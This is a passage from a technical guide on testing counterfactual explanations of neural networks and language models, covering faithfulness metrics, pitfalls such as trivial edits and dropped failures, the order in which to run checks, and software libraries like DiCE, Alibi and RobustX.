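They used this score to rank six sources of explanations, including random choices and the regression's own weights. They then ranked the same sources by how many of the truly important features each found. The two rankings were identical on census data, a correlation of 1.0. On film reviews, one neighbouring pair swapped places, giving a correlation of 0.94. The best competing test, which deletes the listed features instead of changing them, reached 0.83 on both datasets.

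There are only six sources, and the test also suits linear models unusually well. If the model's score is $w^\top x + b$, the distance to the decision boundary when only feature $j$ changes is $|w^\top x + b| / |w_j|$. A larger $|w_j|$ means a shorter distance, so the test largely recovers the weights, which are also the right answers. In a neural network, a feature's effect can vary from one input to the next, so success on logistic regression doesn't show that the test would work on neural networks.

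### When two tests disagree

Without known answers, researchers can at least compare tests with each other. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations that language models wrote for their own answers. One test averages three checks, such as whether the model detects when important words are missing from the input. The other rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model then gives that answer. The two tests produced conflicting results for about half of the explanations.

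That figure may exaggerate how much the tests conflict. The averaged test gives graded scores, and Dhaini and colleagues counted only the top quarter in each dataset as faithful. If three-quarters of the explanations passed the rewriting test, the two tests would give different results for at least half of them, even if both ranked the explanations in the same order.

Better evidence of a real difference comes from an experiment in which the researchers used each test to choose worked examples for a prompt. On maths problems, the examples rated most faithful on the averaged test lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points compared with random examples. Examples chosen with the rewriting test lowered it by 40.5 points. The choice of test clearly matters, but accuracy doesn't show which test measures faithfulness better.

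### Why human approval isn't enough

Asking people to rate explanations isn't a reliable way to check the tests. For the loan network, most people would reject the true explanation, "debt 41", and accept the false one, "debt 32". *Unifying VXAI* describes the same difficulty with heat maps. If a map highlights an unexpected part of an image, a viewer can't tell whether the map is wrong or the model relies on that part.

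People can also rate an explanation without knowing whether it is true. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) used a dataset in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals for qualities such as trust and completeness. The dataset's creators had altered some of the generated counterfactuals by hand to widen the range of quality. An altered counterfactual may no longer change the model's output, but the raters could not check this.

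*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of 85 counterfactuals, all of them valid, from 167 people. A single factor explained 74% of the variation in the ratings for accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, so people seem to have formed one overall impression. That impression correlated only weakly with seven standard measures, such as the number of changed features and the distance to real data, although the study was large enough to detect only strong correlations reliably. The weak correlations are a problem for anyone who uses those measures to predict what people will like, but they don't show that the measures fail to describe the model.

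*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) cites a survey in which only 31% of papers on counterfactuals included any user evaluation, and only 7% compared different methods with users. In the paper's own study, 42 people created counterfactuals by editing images of digits that a neural network had misclassified. They saw the network's label and the correct one, and edited each image to help the network get it right. The study used 50 digits, and five more people edited 30 doodles.

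People made larger edits to the digits than three of the four algorithms, including Wachter's method. Half of the participants were told to make the smallest possible changes. They made smaller edits than the other half, but still larger ones than those three algorithms. People also made more meaningful changes. When the network mistook a doodle of a helicopter for a mushroom, they added rotor blades, whereas the algorithms changed a few pixels almost invisibly.

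The study reasonably treats the human edits as the ground truth for plausibility, but they can't be the ground truth for faithfulness. Participants drew on what they knew about fives and helicopters, not on how this network responded to particular changes. Almost any competent network would recognise a helicopter with clear rotor blades, so the edit reveals little about where this network's boundary between helicopters and mushrooms lies. A generator rewarded for imitating people would learn to leave out small changes that fool the network. Scores based on overlap with the words that people mark as important have the same weakness.

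People can still help to test faithfulness by predicting outputs, as in simulatability tests, instead of rating explanations. An explanation can win approval without helping people predict outputs, as Chen and colleagues found when convincing explanations were no more precise than others. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* describes a study of an app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Explanations didn't improve people's predictions, yet people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

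### Trivial edits

A generator can get a high score with edits that carry no information. If it sets debt to 0 for every applicant who earns at least 10 thousand, its validity on the loan network is perfect. If it returns every application unchanged, its average distance is zero and its results look exactly as realistic as the originals.

Testers can guard against this by scoring these two dummy generators alongside the real ones. If a dummy does well on a measure, a high score on that measure alone is not evidence of a good explanation. The generator that changes nothing scores badly on validity, and the one that always returns "debt 0" scores badly on excess distance.

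Combining validity and distance into one number can hide a low success rate. If someone used the ratio from Ge and colleagues to compare generators, one that makes changes of 0.1 and succeeds 10% of the time would score $0.1/0.1 = 1$. One that always succeeds, with changes averaging 6, would score $1/6 \approx 0.17$. Testers should therefore report validity and distance separately.

An edit may also change a language model's answer merely by disturbing the text. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) includes a placebo, an edit that keeps the meaning of a task and so should not change the answer. A tester could pair each counterfactual with a harmless rewording of about the same length. If the counterfactuals change the answer in 60% of cases and the rewordings change it in 45%, most of the counterfactuals' apparent success may be unrelated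 to their content.

### Dropped failures

Leaving out failed searches can make a generator look better on measures other than validity too. The generator that Liedeker and colleagues used found valid counterfactuals for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in a dataset on obesity and 25 of 60 heart patients. This didn't undermine their study, which needed only a varied set of examples to rate. But an average distance calculated from the same results would cover only the roughly half of inputs for which the generator succeeded, which are probably the easier ones.

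To compare distances fairly, testers should use only the inputs for which every method succeeded, and report the proportion of failures separately, as *CONFEX* (2025) does. If it isn't clear how to count missing answers, testers can run the analysis twice, first counting them as failures and then leaving them out. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* does this for missing or unreadable answers, and the gap it measures is larger when they count as failures.

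### Training on the test

A generator can also score well on a measure because its designers built it to satisfy that measure. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) describes a generator that optimises validity and searches only among plausible inputs, and evaluates it on validity and plausibility. Grading it on validity is fair, because running the network shows whether a counterfactual is valid. But a good plausibility score may show only that the search stayed within the inputs it was restricted to.

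The usual control is to grade the generator on a measure that wasn't used to build it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, show why this matters for language models. They trained models to write reasoning that scored well on one faithfulness test, then graded the reasoning on others. Training Llama 3.1 8B on Adding Mistakes raised its score on that test from 0.097 to 0.191. Its score on Early Answering barely changed, from 0.121 to 0.119, and its score on Paraphrasing, where 0 is ideal, worsened from −0.022 to −0.038.

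Training a model on Adding Mistakes worsened its Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 settings. The researchers suggest that the two tests conflict because Adding Mistakes rewards answers that change when the reasoning changes, while Paraphrasing rewards answers that stay the same. Overall, training on one of the four reasoning-disruption tests improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, so the tests do have something in common.

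A different kind of test makes a model forget the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Training on this test carried over to other tests more consistently, improving scores in 47 of 55 comparisons.

A separate measure can still share a weakness with the one used in training. Even if a generator does well on both, we should also test whether it can correctly explain networks whose rules we know, such as the bank's network that uses only income.

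## In what order should the checks be run, and with what software?

There is no standard order. *Unifying VXAI* sorts the measures from 362 publications on evaluating explanations into 41 groups and concludes that the field has no agreed protocol. A sensible order still saves work, because a quick check can make a slower one unnecessary. It also prevents mistakes, because some results mean little without those from earlier checks.

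The table gives a workable order. The costs are rough figures for one counterfactual, and a "run" means passing one input through the network.

| Check | Access needed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Validity | Outputs | 1 run, or 30 to 100 per input if outputs vary |
| 2. Undoing parts of the change | Outputs | 1 run per changed feature, and about 10 to narrow down a number |
| 3. Minimality | Outputs for sampling, weights for an exact solver | 50 to many thousands of runs, or seconds to hours of solving |
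| 4. Connection to training data | Outputs and training data | About 100 runs along a line, or thousands for a local risk assessment |
| 5. Dependence on the network | The generator, and either the weights or a replacement network | Several complete searches |
| 6. Stability | The generator, and the training data and code if retraining | Several complete searches, or about 30 retrained networks with 1 run on each |
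| 7. Prediction on new inputs | Outputs and an observer | 1 run and 2 predictions for each of several hundred inputs |

None of these checks needs gradients, but some generators do, and the tester has to rerun the generator to check dependence and stability. Seldon, the company behind the Alibi library, warns that its search typically needs many more model runs when it has to estimate gradients from outputs alone. By default, Seldon's basic search can take up to 10,000 steps. For a digit image with 784 pixels, estimating the gradient takes at least 784 extra runs per step, so a search that used every step would need nearly 8 million runs.

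### Why this order

Validity should be checked first because the check takes little compute and the later checks depend on it. Without it, a method can look more robust than it is. On Kostrzewa and Zięba's wine quality dataset, ROAR-LIME's valid counterfactuals survived changes to the network 93.1% of the time, close to the result for RNCE, one of the most robust methods. But if ROAR-LIME's invalid counterfactuals count as failures, its score falls to 67.8%, which is worse than returning the nearest suitable training example.

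The next check is to undo parts of the change, because a few runs can show that the change isn't minimal. Four runs showed, without a solver, that "debt 20" was too large. If the tester still needs a solver, the smaller change found this way shortens the distance it has to search.

The minimality check comes before the comparison with training data because its search may find a closer counterfactual, such as "debt 41". The tester then has to compare that counterfactual with the training data too.

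The check for dependence on the network tests a generator rather than a single answer, so the tester needs to run it only once for each combination of generator and network. If the generator will write thousands of letters, it makes sense to run this check straight after the validity check, because a generator that ignores the network needs replacing even if its first few letters happen to be true.

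The stability check comes late because retraining takes a lot of computation. Kostrzewa and Zięba made 200 changed versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, and ran all their experiments on a laptop. But their networks had only two layers of 32 units, and doing the same with a large image classifier would be much harder.

The tester should decide which kind of change to the network matters before running any of these checks. On the breast cancer data, counterfactuals from APΔS remained valid 94% of the time after small random changes to the weights, but only 11% of the time after the network was retrained from a different random start. The small changes altered about 1% of the networks' predictions on average, compared with nearly 5% for retraining.

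Prediction on new inputs comes last because it needs an observer and many inputs, and because a poor result has many possible causes. The counterfactual may be false or much too large, or the network may have a second group of approvals that one counterfactual can't reveal. The earlier checks help to tell these causes apart.

The same order works for a language model that explains itself, with two substitutions. Exact solvers can't handle such a large network, so the tester has to sample smaller edits or use a table small enough to try every row. The tester also compares the model's edits with a second model's edits instead of running the random-weights test.

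### The four loan answers

The table applies the checks in this order to the four answers for the applicant who earns 40 and owes 36. It leaves out the check for dependence on the network, because either a good or a bad generator could have produced any of the answers. The stability column uses the earlier retrained network, whose constant changed from −10 to −12. The predictions are for the four new applicants used to illustrate simulatability. An observer could predict two of their outcomes correctly without any explanation.

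| Answer | Valid | Smaller change in the same direction works | Excess distance (L1) | Path to an approved customer | Valid after retraining | Correct predictions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "debt 32" | no | – | – | – | – | – | False |
| "debt 20" | yes | yes | 11 | yes | yes | 2 of 4 | True but oversized |
| "debt 30" | yes | no | 1 | yes | no | 3 of 4 | True and supported by data, but not nearest |
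| "debt 41" | yes | no | 0 | no | no | 3 of 4 | Nearest, and exposes a fault |

The last prediction score is for an observer who takes "debt 41" to mean that the bank lends only to people who owe at least 1 thousand more than they earn. This observer correctly predicts approval for the applicant in debt, but wrongly predicts refusal for the one who earns 45 and owes 30.

Which failures matter depends on what the reader wants. For an applicant who wants advice, the best answer is still "debt 30", or "debt 28" if the bank may retrain its network. He cares about finding the smallest change only among those he is willing to make.

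An engineer who wants a bug report needs only validity and minimality, so she should use "debt 41" even though it fails after retraining. The retrained network refuses "debt 41" but approves "debt 41.4", so the fault is still there and has moved by only 0.4 thousand.

### From a symptom to the next check

When a counterfactual looks odd, a validity check gives good evidence of whether the generator or the network is at fault. If the network gives the output listed in the counterfactual, then the counterfactual at least describes the network's real behaviour. The next table lists things to try for some common symptoms.

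| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every counterfactual is invalid | Wrong network version, preprocessing or file conversion | Compare raw scores from both copies of the network on the original inputs |
| The search succeeds, but the version in the letter fails | Rounding, or a mixture of categories | Rerun the network on the unrounded values |
| Much of the change is unnecessary | A search that ignores distance or stops too early | Undo parts of the change, then measure the excess distance |
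| The nearest counterfactual looks absurd | A region with no training examples | Look for a path to a real case, and tell the engineers |
| Networks with different rules get the same answers | A generator that ignores the network | Randomise the weights, or use a network with a known rule |
| Different seeds give different answers | A search that gets stuck, or several equally close answers | Compare the distances and add starting points |
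| Similar people get opposite advice | A real jump, or a closer answer that the search missed | Measure each person's distance to the other's counterfactual |
| Answers survive small weight changes but not retraining | A stability test that was too mild | Retrain with new seeds and resampled data |
| A language model's edit works only in the original conversation | The model repeats the target answer or sticks to its first one | Use a fresh context window |
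| People like an explanation but don't predict any better | A persuasive explanation with little information | Examine the inputs they got wrong |

### Generators with some checks built in

DiCE and Alibi are mainly for generating counterfactuals, but both include some checks. DiCE's documentation describes three search methods that work with any model: random sampling, a genetic algorithm, and a search for the nearest suitable training example. DiCE also has a gradient search for networks built in TensorFlow or PyTorch. Of the four methods, only the training-example search needs the whole training set. In the documentation's examples, random sampling finds two counterfactuals in under half a second, while the gradient search takes about 9 seconds per person in PyTorch and 94 seconds for one person in TensorFlow.

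DiCE checks validity by comparing the model's probability with a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. It can also reverse unnecessary changes but, according to its source code, only for numerical features whose change is already small. The default limit is the 10th percentile of the distances between the feature's values and their median in the training data, or a typical distance if that is smaller. If the bank's customers had debts spread evenly from 0 to 50 thousand, the limit would be 2.5 thousand. DiCE would not reverse the change to "debt 20", because that change of 16 thousand exceeds the limit.

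DiCE's setting for limiting which features may change is also useful for testing. If DiCE may change only debt and finds "debt 30", then a debt of 36 was necessary for the refusal, in the sense that changing it alone reverses the decision. If DiCE may change only income and finds "income 46", then the debt wasn't sufficient for the refusal. The documentation treats the absence of a counterfactual as evidence that a feature is sufficient, but a random search can miss counterfactuals that exist.

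Alibi's basic search can overshoot the smallest change that flips a decision. Its default target is a probability of 1 with a tolerance of 0.05, so a counterfactual has to reach 0.95. If the loan network converted its score to a probability with the usual logistic function, a score of 0 would give 0.5, and reaching 0.95 would take a score of about 2.9. The applicant would then have to close a gap of 8.9 thousand instead of 6 thousand. The tester could lower the target, but only to 0.55 at that tolerance, because a target of 0.5 would allow a probability of 0.45, which is a refusal.

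Alibi also calculates trust scores, which Seldon recommends for judging whether a counterfactual belongs to its new class. The score is the counterfactual's distance from the original class divided by its distance from the new one, so a higher score is better. "Debt 41" is at least 11 from every approved customer. If the data include a refused customer with an income of 40 and a debt of 39, only 2 away, the score is at most 2/11, or 0.18, so "debt 41" looks much more like a refusal. This check needs training data, although Seldon lists the basic search as needing none. Alibi computes gradients automatically only for TensorFlow and Keras networks, so PyTorch users may have to convert theirs. That conversion went wrong for one network in the comparison by Kareem and colleagues.

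Neither library is very active. Microsoft Research's *DiCE* (2019) project page now carries a note that the research has concluded. The latest version on the *dice-ml* page of piwheels, a Python package index, dates from July 2025, nearly two years after the previous one. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of alibi* dates Alibi 0.9.6 to April 2024, and that version was still the latest in November 2026. Alibi moved in 2024 from an open-source licence to the Business Source License, which by default doesn't permit production use.

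### Libraries for comparing and repairing counterfactuals

CEL, the benchmark from Furman and colleagues, measures validity, distance, sparsity and plausibility the same way for all its methods. It doesn't yet measure robustness. The older CARLA library, from 2021, also combines several generators with evaluation measures and datasets. Furman and colleagues object that it doesn't fix the models, preprocessing and constraints, so studies that use it may not be comparable. Dandl and colleagues note that CARLA runs each method's original code, which often accepts models from only certain libraries.

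Dandl and colleagues' R package, *counterfactuals*, has formulas for the same four properties as CEL, but the two packages can give different results for plausibility. The R package measures a counterfactual's distance to the nearest training examples of any class, so a refused customer with an income of 40 and a debt of 40 would make "debt 41" look realistic. CEL instead estimates how common inputs like the counterfactual are among those the model assigns to the new class. No approved customer in the bank's data owes more than he earns, so CEL's measure is more likely to show that "debt 41" is unrealistic.

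The most complete library for testing stability is *RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025). It accepts counterfactuals from any generator and tests them against retraining, small weight changes, changed inputs and rival models. It also includes Mohammadi and colleagues' exact solver, which a tester can use to measure excess distance on a small network. In an example with 102 inputs and a network with eight hidden units, the solver took 3.4 seconds. None of the solver's counterfactuals passed the interval test for small weight changes, while all of RNCE's passed but were about twice as far from the original inputs. Kostrzewa and Zięba have also released code for their eight kinds of change.

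*xai-cola* (Zhu and You, 2026) presents a library that removes unnecessary changes from any generator's counterfactuals while keeping them valid. If it can remove any, the original counterfactual wasn't the sparsest possible. On neural networks, it reduced the number of changed features by 8% to 45%, depending on the generator and the dataset. The underlying method did better in the original study, *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, 2024), where 26% to 45% of the edits were enough for the same effect. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different generators and models, and the newer one calculates importance for whole features instead of one-hot columns.

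Julia users have CounterfactualExplanations.jl, and JuliaTrustworthyAI's documentation for it includes a version of DiCE.

### Tools for language models

The code that Karvonen and colleagues released for CHIVE automates repeated edits to prompts. An investigation needs 150 to 450 responses in addition to those to the original prompt. It costs about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus as the investigator, and less than a tenth of that with Qwen3.5-397B. A cheaper investigator may find less interesting behaviour, but the measured effects of its edits are just as trustworthy, because they come from rerunning the model. CHIVE shows whether an edit changes behaviour, but it doesn't search for the smallest edit that would.

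A tester with only a few examples may prefer Google's Language Interpretability Tool, which lets users edit a text in a browser and compare the model's outputs. This is enough to check validity and undo parts of an edit by hand.

### Choosing a combination

The table summarises the main options. Anyone planning to rely on CARLA, the R package or RobustX should first check for recent changes to the code, because a paper's date shows only when its authors described the software.

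| Software | Checks it supports | Main gaps | Evidence of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | Validity, undoing small numerical changes | Minimality, stability | Release in July 2025, research project concluded |
| Alibi | Validity, closeness to the new class | Minimality, stability | Release in April 2024 |
| CARLA | Several standard measures | Fixed conditions for comparison | Paper from 2021 |
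| CEL | Validity, distance, sparsity, plausibility | Stability | Paper from July 2026 |
| *counterfactuals* (R) | Validity, distance, sparsity, plausibility | Plausibility for the new class | Paper from 2023 |
| RobustX | Validity, distance, stability | Connection to training data | Paper from February 2025 |
| xai-cola | Undoing unnecessary changes | Stability | Paper from February 2026 |
| CHIVE | Effects of edits on language models | Minimality | Code released in 2026 |

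For a small PyTorch network that takes tabular data, a tester could use xai-cola to remove unnecessary changes, RobustX to measure excess distance and stability, and CEL to measure plausibility. None of these libraries tests whether the generator depends on the network, so the tester would have to write code to randomise the weights or swap in a network with a known rule.
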